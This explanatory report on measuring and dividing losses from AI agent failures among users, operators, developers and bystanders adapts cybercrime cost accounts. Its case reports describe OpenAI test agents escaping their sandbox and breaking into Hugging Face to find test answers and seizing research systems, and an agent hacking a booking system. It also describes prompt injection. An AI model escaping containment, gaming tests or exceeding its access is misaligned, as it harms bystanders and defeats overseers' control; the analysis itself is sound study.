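# Measuring how harms from AI agent failures fall on users, operators and bystanders

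## Agents, failures and the parties they affect

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments, to complete a task. Its mistakes can therefore cause immediate losses of money, time or property. For example, an agent might delete records, make a wrong purchase or enter another company's computer system. The loss may fall on the person who set the task, the firm that runs the agent, the company that made the underlying model, or people who never agreed to deal with the agent. Estimating these losses and who bears them is a young field that draws on insurance, liability law and the economics of cybercrime.

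### What an agent is, and how many firms use one

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of three steps. A large language model plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available to it, and observes the outcome. ("Plans" here means producing text that would count as a plan if a person had written it.) Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back, and may pause for a person's approval.

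An agent with a payment tool can lose someone's money directly, whereas a chatbot without one can cause a loss only if a person acts on its bad answer. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) singles out tools for irreversible actions for this reason, and gives cryptocurrency transfers as the clearest example of immediate, permanent damage.

Many firms are now exposed to this kind of loss, though estimates of how many depend on what surveys ask. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, found in its US survey for the third quarter of 2026 that 62% of organisations were building, testing or deploying agents, up from 53% a quarter earlier. That figure includes pilots that no customer has used as well as live systems. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, used a stricter measure and found that 40% of respondents at organisations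 with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, compared with 22% at smaller ones. Official statistics suggest some caution about both surveys. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that only about 35% of firms with ten or more employees were using any AI technology in June 2026, and it notes that surveys of senior executives tend to give higher numbers. None of these figures measures how many actions agents take or how much money they can access, which an insurer would want to know.

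### What counts as a failure

An agent failure is an action by an agent that its user or operator (the firm that runs the agent) did not intend and that causes loss. This definition is narrower than some because it requires loss. Reid and colleagues treat a failure and its consequence as separate steps, and recovery measures such as a backup can intervene between them. Under the narrower definition, a deletion that a backup reverses before anyone notices is a near miss rather than a failure. The backup still costs money, which counts as a cost of defence.

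Intention is harder to establish. People ask for results in ordinary language, while an agent's permissions cover single operations, such as running a command or opening a folder. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, locates failures in the gap between what users authorise and what agents produce. A user can approve every step in a long sequence, each of which looks reasonable, without intending the final result. Vague requests add a further difficulty. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out my inbox" has stated no result against which to judge the deletion of old mail. Huang argues that such an instruction gives the agent permission to act but does not define a task. Whether to count these cases as failures is a matter of judgement, and two careful people may well count differently.

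A crime that somebody deliberately commits with an agent is not an agent failure. This exclusion has to be explicit because the agent's operator usually did not intend the crime, just as operators do not intend failures. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which then automated major stages of the attack. The agent did what the attackers wanted, so their victims' losses belong in an account of cybercrime.

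An agent tricked by an outsider is the borderline case. In what security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent reads it during a legitimate task and sends the user's files to the attacker. This fits the definition of a failure because neither the user nor the operator intended it, but it is also a crime because the attacker did. It is probably best to count such cases as failures but report them separately, since crime statistics may already include the same loss.

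Existing records do not settle which role each party held in an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the hackers in one incident as "deployers" of an AI system alongside Meta, the company whose system they exploited. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings. It replaces the databases' labels with roles assigned from legal definitions.

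### The four parties

The *developer* is the company that makes the underlying AI model. The *operator* is the firm that runs the agent or builds it into a product. The *user* is the person or firm that gives the agent its task. A *bystander* is anyone harmed by the agent who has no agreement about the agent with its developer, operator or user. One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic is both developer and operator of Claude Code, and a firm that builds an agent for its own staff is both operator and user.

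A bystander may have a contract with one of the other parties, as long as the contract does not cover the agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that log in to a user's account on somebody else's platform, includes harms that such agents may cause to the platform and to third parties: leaked private data, fraud, extra load on the system and security holes. The platform has an agreement with the user, but if that agreement does not cover automated use, the platform is a bystander to the agent.

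Agent failures can also harm bystanders while benefiting the user. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else to give him a place.

Other writers divide the parties differently, so readers need to convert their figures before comparing them. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the European Union's AI Act in speaking of providers and deployers, whom they call "AI actors", and they call everyone affected an "AI subject". Their two opening examples are a student whom Google's Gemini chatbot told to die and Turkish news outlets that lost readers when Google changed its search algorithms. Both are AI subjects, although the student was a user and the outlets were bystanders, so a count of harmed AI subjects merges the two groups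 that matter most for the division of losses. The Act also does not treat a person who uses AI privately as a deployer, so a consumer with a shopping agent is not an "AI actor" in that scheme, even though the consumer set the task.

Lawyers have long distinguished the principal who delegates, the agent who acts, and the third party who deals with the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies these terms to AI and observes that efforts to align models with human values have so far focused on the relationship between provider and user and left out third parties. A third party in the legal sense is not always a bystander, since a shop that knowingly accepts orders from shopping agents has agreed to deal with them. The term "affected stakeholder" in the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is closer to "bystander", but it covers any entity that AI decisions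 or outputs affect indirectly, whether or not the entity agreed to anything.

### One firm in two roles

A hypothetical firm of eight people sells appointment software to 40 dental practices. Its programmers use a coding agent sold by a second company and running on a third company's model. The firm is the user, the second company is the operator, and the third is the developer. The dental practices are bystanders because, although they have a contract with the firm for booking software, none of them agreed to let a coding agent work on the database that holds their appointments. Their patients are bystanders too.

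A year later the firm adds an agent to its product that reschedules appointments when a receptionist asks. The firm is the operator of this new agent, the dental practice is the user, and a patient whose appointment disappears is a bystander. The firm is also still a user of its coding agent. A party's role depends on the agent and the task, so a table that always lists a company as an operator will put some of its losses in the wrong column.

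*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request, so one agent can be the user of another. This is a reasonable way to describe how software fits together, but it does not help with measuring losses, because an agent has no money or time of its own to lose. When agents hand work to one another, any loss must be recorded against the people and firms behind them.

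### Harm, cost and who is left with it

Harm is any setback to a person or firm in money, time, property, health, privacy or opportunity. For example, a patient is harmed if they take a morning off work for an appointment that no longer exists. The money value of a harm is the sum that would make up for it, and the patient's hourly wage might give a rough estimate in this case. Some harms, such as the leak of a medical record, have no obvious price, and any figure for them depends heavily on the method used.

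Suppose the programmers tell the coding agent to clear out old test data, and it deletes the live appointments. The firm's staff spend 50 hours, worth $4,000, on repairs. The 40 practices stand idle for part of a day, which costs them $500 each. Three hundred patients each lose an hour, valued at $20. Afterwards the firm refunds each practice a month's fee of $150. The operator's terms of service exclude liability, so the operator pays nothing, and neither does the developer.

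| Party | Loss at first | Effect of the refund | Loss in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm (user) | $4,000 | +$6,000 | $10,000 |
| Dental practices (bystanders) | $20,000 | −$6,000 | $14,000 |
| Patients (bystanders) | $6,000 | none | $6,000 |
| Operator and developer | $0 | none | $0 |
| Total | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

*Private cost* is what the decision-maker pays, here the $10,000 paid by the firm that chose to give the agent access to live data. *Social cost* is the total cost to everyone, here $30,000. An *externality* is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision and that the decision-maker does not pay, such as the $20,000 left with the practices and patients. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the phrase "externality of action" for harm that an agent does to people who were not party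 to the delegation.

A *transfer* is a payment that moves a loss between parties without changing the total, as the $6,000 refund does. The *first bearer* is the party a loss first falls on, and the *final bearer* is the party left with it after refunds, insurance and damages. The practices are the first bearers of the $6,000 loss that the refund covers, and the firm is the final bearer.

Transfers are easy to count twice when adding up losses. Adding the $10,000 in the firm's books to the $20,000 that the practices reported and the patients' $6,000 gives $36,000, which counts the refund twice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) avoids this error in its model of competing AI companies by counting as consumer harm only the part that the companies' fines do not already cover.

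People disagree about how much of an externality remains in the long run. Allmendinger and colleagues summarise the debate over what companies should tell investors. One side holds that harm to others eventually returns to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. To the extent that this happens, the externality shrinks and the company's private cost moves towards the social cost. The other side wants companies to report harm to outsiders even when it never costs the company anything, which assumes that much of the harm never returns to the company. The disagreement is largely a factual one about who ultimately bears the harm.

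The size of a loss therefore has to be kept separate from the question of who ends up bearing it. The refund in the example does not change the size of the loss, but it greatly changes how the loss is divided. Measuring the size requires listing the harms and putting a price on each. Cybercrime researchers further split the total into direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defence. Finding out who bears the loss requires tracing money through refunds, insurance claims and courts, often for years.

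Who caused the loss is a third question. Reid and colleagues call this attribution, and it depends on the *trace*, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and messages during a task. They consider attribution a fairly simple matter of record keeping with a single agent, but with several agents it can be hard to find the fault in a chain of actions. Even a perfect trace would not show who finally bears the loss. In the dental case, it would show that the operator's product deleted the appointments, but the operator paid nothing.

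### Why a total misleads

Suppose the software firm could keep the agent away from live data by giving it a separate copy of the database, at a cost of $3,000 a year, and that this would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 25% to 5%. The accident costs $30,000 in all, so the copy would save society an average of $6,000 a year (20% of $30,000) and is worth buying. But the firm bears only $10,000 of the loss, so it would save an average of only $2,000 a year and will not buy the copy if it considers only its own finances.

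An official who knew only the total loss would not understand why the firm failed to protect itself, and a firm that mistook the total for its own loss would overestimate what it could save by doing so. The same gap appears in Choi's model of a firm that weighs the productivity gains from AI against its expected losses from security breaches, where harm to outsiders makes society's loss larger than the loss the firm takes into account. If outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the firm loses, an accident with probability *p* that costs the firm *L* has an expected social cost of (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, but the firm counts only *p* × *L*. In the dental example *e* is 2, so the firm's decision leaves out two thirds of the loss.

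A transfer can change that decision without changing the total cost of the accident. If the firm's contracts required it to cover the practices' whole loss, an accident would cost the firm $24,000 and the precaution would save it $4,800 a year, more than the $3,000 price. The accident would still cost $30,000 in total, and the patients' $6,000 would still be uncompensated. Economists have several theories about whether the firm should bear that loss. The operator might be able to prevent the accident more cheaply than any of its customers could, by building in a check that blocks the deletion of live data for all of them. In the example, the operator bears none of the loss, so its only financial reason to add the check is the fear of losing customers.

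## The cost accounts of cybercrime studies, adapted to agents

Cybercrime researchers have argued since at least 2011 about how to add up losses that fall on many people, most of whom never report them. Agent failures pose much the same problem. The cost accounts developed in that debate are probably the best starting point for estimating what agent failures cost, although several of the categories need changing.

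### The £27 billion estimate

In February 2011 the UK Cabinet Office released *The Cost of Cyber Crime*, a report by Detica, a security consultancy owned by the defence company BAE Systems. The report estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27bn a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Companies bore £21bn of that, and citizens and the government about £3bn each.

Detica based its smaller figures on some data. For identity theft, it multiplied the number of reported cases by an average cost and adjusted for its own estimate that victims report only one case in 15. The largest item was £9.2bn for stolen intellectual property, such as designs and trade secrets. For each industry, Detica estimated the value of the intellectual property, the share that criminals steal, how much of the stolen part they can exploit, and how much revenue the owner then loses, and multiplied these together. The share stolen was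 close to a guess, and Detica conceded on page 16 that it "cannot at present be measured with any degree of confidence".

The Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper gave the main reason to doubt the estimate in a post the same day, *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011). Intellectual property theft and espionage made up 60% of the total, and Detica had not published the theft probabilities behind that figure. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Government’s £27bn cyber crime figure slammed as 'sales promotion exercise'*, Peter Sommer of the London School of Economics complained of "fake precision" and said the report concentrated on areas where BAE had services to sell. Detica's technical director, Henry Harrison, defended the report as a "first effort" in Information Age's *Cost of cyber crime is not science fiction, says Detica*, arguing that nobody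 can call something an economic problem without quantifying it. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the inputs. The UK government's *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011) now carries a note directing readers to a later review.

A similar estimate of total losses for agents would multiply the number of agents in use by the failures per agent and the loss per failure. An error in any one factor would change the total by the same proportion, so a total based on a guessed failure rate would also be a guess.

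### Four categories

After the Detica report, the chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, Mark Welland, asked a group of academics for "more defensible numbers", as the group recalled in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Debunking cybercrime myths*. The result came out in 2012. Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, began by discarding Detica's categories. Detica had listed costs in anticipation of crime, as a consequence of it and in response to it, plus indirect costs. The "consequence" heading mixed money missing from an account, which somebody can in principle count, with weakened competitiveness, which is much harder to assess. Anderson and colleagues used these four categories instead:

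- *Criminal revenue* is the gross receipts from a crime, with no deduction for the criminal's expenses. For phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords, it is the money that the criminals withdraw from victims' accounts.
- *Direct losses* are the losses, damage or suffering of the victim. They include the withdrawn money, the time that customer and bank spend resetting the account, the purchases a victim has to put off, and the attention that people lose to spam.
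- *Indirect losses* fall on society because a type of crime exists, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. If people distrust online banking, for example, banks have to keep more branch staff.
- *Defence costs* are the costs of prevention: spam filters, antivirus software, training, fraud detection and police work. They also include inconvenience, such as missing an important email because a filter took it for spam.

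The cost of a crime to society is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. This sum excludes criminal revenue because that revenue is largely the victims' own money, but it is useful for comparison. For example, a thief who strips the lead from a church roof may earn very little and leave damage that costs tens of thousands to repair.

The 2012 study found that this lopsidedness was typical of the newer crimes:

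| Type of crime | Example | Direct cost per citizen per year | Indirect and defence costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional crime that has moved online | Tax and welfare fraud | Low hundreds of dollars | Defence and enforcement cost much less than the sum stolen |
| Crime that the internet has transformed | Payment card fraud | A few dollars to a few tens of dollars | Defence costs are similar to losses; business lost through fear of fraud is several times higher |
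| New computer crime | Fake antivirus software | Tens of cents | At least ten times what the criminals earn |

The best-known example is a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. It sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7m. Worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1bn. That spending covered all spam, but even a third of $1bn is more than 100 times what the owners earned. Anderson and colleagues concluded that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on catching criminals. Detica could not have reached this conclusion because it had left out the cost of preventive security as ordinary business spending.

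They also refused to give a total. Some rows of their table came from payment records, while others were extremely rough estimates. They admitted having "no real evidence" for their figure for advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay a small sum upfront to receive a large one that doesn't exist.

### What changed in 2019 and 2026

Most of the same team repeated the study in 2019 as *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. The overall pattern and the policy advice had hardly changed. About half of all property crime was now online, which the team could only suppose in 2012. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of payments, because people were paying for so much more online. Agent failures could easily rise in number while falling as a share of tasks, so failure counts should be reported with task counts.

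There were also new crimes. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk by one of the team, gives the FBI's figures for scams that trick firms into paying false invoices or making bogus transfers. Reported losses rose from $226m in 2014 to nearly $1.3bn in 2018. The team also had to decide how to treat NotPetya, self-spreading malware that a state released and that caused large losses at companies. This is perhaps the closest that cybercrime comes to an agent failure, since much of the damage fell on firms that were not the target. Clayton warns against trusting first reports of such losses. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first estimated one such loss at $255m and later cut the figure to $84m.

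*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), the newest account of this kind, does give a total. The researchers reviewed 27 estimates and put worldwide damages at about $500bn a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100bn to $1tn. This includes about $200bn in individuals' direct losses, $200bn in businesses' losses and response costs, and $100bn in defence spending. They preferred surveys of victims to crime reports, although a few extreme answers can distort a survey average. They also show that crime reports are a poor basis for a total because the result depends heavily on the share of losses victims are assumed to report. The FBI recorded $16.6bn of losses in 2024. If the world's losses are 3.8 times America's, the global figure is $631bn if victims report 10% of losses and about $70bn if they report 90%.

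The 2012 and 2026 accounts use the word "indirect" differently. Suppose a clinic's staff cannot work because its records are down. Under the 2012 definitions this is a direct loss, since the clinic is an identifiable victim. Lukosiute and colleagues class business interruption as indirect and leave out all indirect costs, so the $500bn excludes the clinic's loss. The 2012 definition is better suited to agent failures, because lost working time is likely to be a large part of what they cost.

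### Whose gain replaces the criminal's?

Agent failures usually produce no criminal revenue, except in cases of prompt injection, where an outsider tricks the agent. But Anderson and colleagues used that category to compare what the people who caused the harm gained with what everyone else lost. For agents, the natural way to keep this comparison is to replace criminal revenue with the gain to the party that took the risk.

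The amount a party saved by skipping a safeguard that would have made the failure less likely is a more useful figure to enter than the operator's total saving from automation. The total seems too broad, since most of it comes from tasks that the agent completes properly, and the operator would have kept much of it even with better safeguards. In the dental example, the figure to enter is the $3,000 a year that the software firm did not spend on a separate copy of its database. The firm was the user there, so the saving should be entered for whoever skipped the safeguard, not automatically for the operator.

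The saving from automation should still have its own line in the accounts. Unlike a phisher's takings, which come from victims, the saving from work that an agent does more cheaply makes society richer. Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about the internet as a whole, which could bring a net gain even if it raised the cost of crime. Subtracting the saving from the losses would hide that the two often go to different people.

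### Lost trust and the cost of checking

Direct losses carry over to agents with little change. Indirect losses need more care because they are easy to inflate. In 2010, 14% of British consumers said that security worries had stopped them buying something online. Most of them bought the goods in a shop instead, so Anderson and colleagues did not count their share of the country's £27bn of online retail sales as a loss. They estimated that society lost perhaps $700m, mainly in the convenience of searching online.

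The same reasoning applies to a firm that gives up its agent after reading about deleted databases. The firm's staff will do the work instead, so the loss is the extra cost of doing it by hand rather than the full value of the work. If customers leave one operator for a competitor, the operator's lost sales are mostly the competitor's gain, so they are closer to a transfer than a cost to society.

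Defence costs for agents include backups, test copies of databases, monitoring, and the time people spend approving actions. They also include legitimate actions that safeguards block, much like legitimate email lost to a spam filter. Many of these measures also serve other purposes. A backup, for example, also protects a firm against fires and careless employees, so only part of its cost belongs in the account. For card payment systems, the 2012 study counted only the $2.4bn that shops spent on terminals, about a third of the full cost, because much of the rest paid for functions other than security.

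### A flaw in a shared model

Several crimes can use the same botnet. "Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" (2012) gives shared infrastructure its own section of the table so that the cost of cleaning infected computers isn't counted three times, under phishing, spam and fake antivirus software.

A flaw in a widely used model corresponds to the botnet. Suppose a model tends to misread a certain kind of date, and 50 operators have built scheduling agents on it. Each missed appointment is a direct loss to a particular victim and is recorded under that failure. The developer's work on a fix and the operators' work in retesting their products are entered once, in a shared row. The retesting could well cost more than the fix. Anderson and colleagues give a comparable example from ordinary software. Each time Google updated the core of the operating system on its employees' computers, the restarts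 alone cost it over $1m in lost work.

The comparison with botnets has limits. Criminals build botnets on purpose and may never be caught, and the owners of the infected machines pay to clean them. An agent's developer is a known company that has a contract with each operator and can often fix a flaw for all of them at once. The costs in a shared row for agents can therefore be divided among the parties fairly easily, whereas the cost of a botnet is spread over millions of computer owners.

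### What to do about distress

Anderson and colleagues included distress in their definition of direct losses but mostly ignored it in practice, explaining that victims generally cannot sue for it and that it is hard to measure. Their comparison with street robbery suggests how much this could leave out. British government figures from 2005 put the average robbery at £109 stolen, £483 in health services, £1,011 in lost output and £3,048 in distress, which was about two thirds of the total. Robbery is far more frightening than a wrong hotel booking, so it would be wrong to apply the same ratio to agents. Interest in the question has grown since 2012, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, which announced the 2019 repeat of the study, also pointed readers to a separate study of the emotional cost.

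Leaving distress out would also make firms' share of the losses look too large, because users and bystanders feel distress and firms do not. But a speculative price for distress could outweigh all the better-measured losses. The best compromise is probably to record distress in a separate row, listing the number of people affected and what happened to them (such as a leaked diagnosis or a missed operation), and to keep it out of the money total unless a court or an agreed scale has set a price.

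### A column for each party

The 2012 categories sort society's costs by type but not by who bears them, and the records behind them can mislead about who does. Banks reported lower card fraud losses after 2008, but Anderson and colleagues suspected that part of the fall came from banks pushing losses onto shops and cardholders. If so, the banks' figures overstated any improvement for society.

In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore, a co-author of both cybercrime studies, divides the FBI's complaints for 2023 by who usually has to pay. Victims reported $628m of losses from frauds for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud, and $11.5bn from frauds for which they usually are not, such as false invoices and investment scams. Moore attributes the gap to banks working hard to stop the frauds they have to pay for. That is plausible,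 but the gap probably overstates the effect, because customers whose bank has refunded them have less reason to complain to the FBI. The types of fraud also differ in other ways, and investment scams alone account for $4.6bn of the losses.

For agents, then, each category needs a column for each party:

| Category | User | Operator | Developer | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipped safeguards | Time saved by approving actions unread | Money saved on backups and checks | Money saved on testing | Usually none |
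| Direct losses | Lost data, wrong purchases, repair time | Recovery work, support calls | Investigating the fault | Wasted trips, leaked data, systems knocked offline |
| Indirect losses | Extra cost of work done by hand | Useful products that nobody dares to buy | Useful models that nobody dares to build on | Slower or dearer service from firms that avoid agents |
| Defence costs | Checking and approving actions | Backups, monitoring, wrongly blocked actions | Safety testing, fixing shared flaws | Keeping unwanted agents out |
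| Distress (not priced) | People affected | Usually none | Usually none | People affected |

Refunds, credits, fines and insurance payments go in separate rows underneath. Each row must add up to zero, which is possible only if everyone who pays or receives money has a column. The table therefore needs columns for the state, which collects fines, and the insurer, which pays claims.

### A worked example

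Suppose an operator runs a scheduling agent for 1,000 small businesses, and the agent deletes their appointment records. The users spend time worth $200,000 restoring them. Some of the users' clients turn up for appointments that no longer exist and lose $30,000 in wasted trips. The operator spends $40,000 on recovery. It then credits the users $120,000 against their bills, and the developer of the underlying model credits the operator $10,000.

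| | Users | Operator | Developer | Bystanders (users' clients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent restoring records | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Wasted trips | $0 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Recovery work | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| **Loss at first** | **$200,000** | **$40,000** | **$0** | **$30,000** | **$270,000** |
| Operator's credit to users | −$120,000 | +$120,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
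| Developer's credit to operator | $0 | −$10,000 | +$10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Loss in the end** | **$80,000** | **$150,000** | **$10,000** | **$30,000** | **$270,000** |

The credits raise the operator's share from 15% to 56% and leave the total at $270,000. The clients' loss stays at $30,000 because credits are owed only under a contract, and the clients have none with the operator or the developer.

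Adding the two credits to the losses would give a false total of $400,000, the same double counting as in the dental example. Figures from victims can lead to this error because victims typically report losses before subtracting refunds or insurance payments, as Lukosiute and colleagues warn. The cost categories can also lead to it. Detica listed compensation to victims as a cost of cybercrime, and Anderson and colleagues treated a bank's compensation to defrauded customers as a direct cost. This compensation is a cost to the bank, but adding it to an account that already includes the customers' stolen money would count the same loss twice.

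The value of the users' time is the least certain number in the table. Anderson and colleagues cite a survey in which the time people spent repairing a stolen identity fell from more than 300 hours in 2004 to 68 in 2009. It covered only 203 victims, all of whom had received help from a support centre. If the users' time in the example were worth $100,000 instead of $200,000, the total would fall to $170,000, and the same credits would leave the users $20,000 better off than if nothing had happened. A change in the assumed hourly wage could therefore determine whether the operator's offer looks generous or inadequate.

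### Errors that people would have made

Cybercrime accounts compare a world with crime to a world without it. That comparison doesn't work for agents, because without the agent somebody would still have kept the appointment records and made mistakes. The 2019 study gives some idea of the harm ordinary mistakes can do, reporting that badly configured systems may by then have caused as many data breaches as phishing.

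The extra loss from using an agent is the average loss with the agent minus the average loss without it, for the same work. If the agent in the example deletes the records once every three years and makes no other errors, its failures cost $90,000 a year on average. Suppose that when employees kept the records, their errors cost the 1,000 businesses $50,000 a year and the businesses' clients $20,000. The agent therefore adds $20,000 a year to the cost of errors.

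After the credits, the users' average yearly loss falls from $50,000 to about $27,000, and their clients' loss falls from $20,000 to $10,000. The operator's loss rises from nothing to $50,000 a year, and the developer now loses about $3,000. The total therefore rises even though users and bystanders are both better off. With different numbers, an agent could reduce the total and still leave bystanders worse off.

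The baseline matters for deciding whether to use the agent at all. Compensation is a separate question, because a client who made a wasted trip has lost the same morning whether an agent or a person deleted the appointment.

It is hard to measure. People's mistakes tend to be small and frequent, and few firms record them, whereas one error by an agent can affect every customer at once. In two years out of three, a study of the firm in the example would find no losses from the agent.

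Banks offer some evidence because many record their operational losses, meaning losses from errors, fraud and system failures. The economist Ping McLemore of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond used data on AI-skilled staff to compare US bank holding companies by their investment in AI. Those that had invested more lost more per dollar of assets, through both small frequent incidents and rare severe ones. The additional losses came from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures, and were larger at banks with weak risk management. This evidence concerns AI in general rather than agents, and banks that invest heavily in AI may differ from the others in ways that also affect their losses. Still, it suggests that automation should not be assumed to reduce errors overall.

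### The Oxford Economics framework

The consultancy Oxford Economics has proposed a cost account specifically for AI incidents. Its *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* (2026) reviews earlier research and companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, then offers a template for recording incidents. A bank would record the type of incident, its causes, its impacts (starting with direct and indirect financial costs), and details such as the kind of AI and the part of the business that used it. HCLTech's publication of the same title lists the five types of incident: operational failures, errors in decision support, trading anomalies, fraud and misuse, and compliance and privacy failures.

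The template does not include an estimate of what AI incidents cost. Alfi and Cone (2026), two of the researchers, say in their introduction, *Mapping the unknown*, that nobody knows the full financial impact and that they have not yet tested the framework with people in the industry. The search of company filings found no explicit description of an AI incident at any financial institution, so there is little data to put into the template.

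Oxford Economics produced the work "in partnership with" HCLTech, a technology company that sells AI services, and labels it a consulting report. Neither company's announcement names a funder, but HCLTech probably paid for at least part of the report, since it uses it in its marketing. Such a company has some interest in making AI incidents look like a serious business problem, as BAE did with cybercrime, although a template without a headline figure leaves less room for exaggeration.

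Its coverage of outsiders looks thin. Alfi and Cone mention that badly managed agents have knocked service providers offline and cost those providers' customers money. But the five types don't distinguish harms by who suffered them, and the announcements name no category for losses to people outside the institution. HCLTech recommends the report to executives, risk managers, technology leaders, regulators and investors. Oxford Economics also criticises existing incident databases for emphasising social impacts too much relative to business ones, which suggests that the focus on the institution's own losses was deliberate. That focus suits a bank that wants to know its own exposure. If the operator in the worked example filled in such a template from its own accounts, it would record its net cost of $150,000 and could easily miss the $30,000 that its users' clients lost.

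## Case reports: who bore the loss in particular incidents

Victims, AI companies and journalists have described a few agent failures in enough detail to trace the loss from one party to the next. The three main incidents below harmed different groups. OpenAI's test agents harmed companies that had no part in the tests. A coding agent used by PocketOS harmed that firm's customers, while Replit's coding agent did little harm to anyone but its user. Almost nobody involved has published a monetary figure, so most of the cost table is empty even for these unusually well-documented cases.

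### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI made the models, ran the agents and set the tasks, so it was developer, operator and user. Hugging Face was a bystander even though OpenAI was one of its customers, because an agreement to use a hosting service doesn't really extend to break-ins by the customer's agents.

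Hugging Face bore the first losses. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents were responsible, lists the repairs. Staff rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agents had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution. The company brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement, tightened access to its systems and set up faster alerts. It found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site. Altered files could have spread the damage to everyone who downloaded them.

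Most of these items are direct losses under the 2012 cybercrime definitions, because an identifiable victim had to repair particular damage. The tighter access and faster alerts are mainly defence costs, only partly attributable to this incident. Closing the security flaw is harder to classify, because Hugging Face would have had to do it eventually, though probably with less urgency. The disclosure gives no hours or invoices for any of this work.

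Safeguards on other companies' models hindered Hugging Face's defence, a less obvious harm that fell on the victim of another company's failure. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the material looked like an attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies those models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

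Hugging Face's users were a second group of bystanders. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes agents downloading four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copying users' private data, including a 731 MB file from one account. Some private records ended up in a public dataset. Much of the copied data seems to have been test material for AI models. Such material loses much of its value once the answers leak, but OpenAI doesn't put a price on the files or say how many people owned them.

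The agents also got into four accounts on four online services, according to Forlini, and used an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal's own platform was unharmed. Neither OpenAI nor Forlini reports what Modal's customer lost in the intrusion.

### A few minutes each for many users

Hugging Face also recommended that users change their access tokens, the keys with which their programs log in, and check their accounts for unusual activity. This takes each person a few minutes, but the site has a great many users. The following figures are all invented and show only how much depends on the response:

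| | Many users respond | Few users respond |
|---|---|---|
| Users who change their tokens | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Time each spends | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Users' loss, at $30 an hour | $1,500,000 | $75,000 |
| Hugging Face's own loss | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Users' share of the total | 71% | 11% |

In the first case the users together lose far more than the company that the agents broke into, although no single user loses more than $3. Nobody claims $3 from OpenAI, so the users would almost certainly bear this loss themselves. Hugging Face could narrow the range fairly easily by comparing how many tokens users changed in the weeks after the announcement with how many they change in an ordinary week, but the minutes per user would still be a guess.

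### What OpenAI lost, and what it had gained

OpenAI's agents also harmed OpenAI. In a separate chain of actions during the same weeks, they took control of parts of its research systems, and OpenAI began fully rebuilding one group of machines. It also paid for lawyers and outside security experts. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. Shelving that model could well be the largest loss of the incident, since training can be very expensive, but OpenAI had never meant to release it and could return to it later. OpenAI reported that its customers lost nothing.

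Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Breached.Company, a security news site, reports that they worked on site without pay. Their staff's time is arguably another loss from the incident that OpenAI did not bear, although the groups presumably learned something useful in return.

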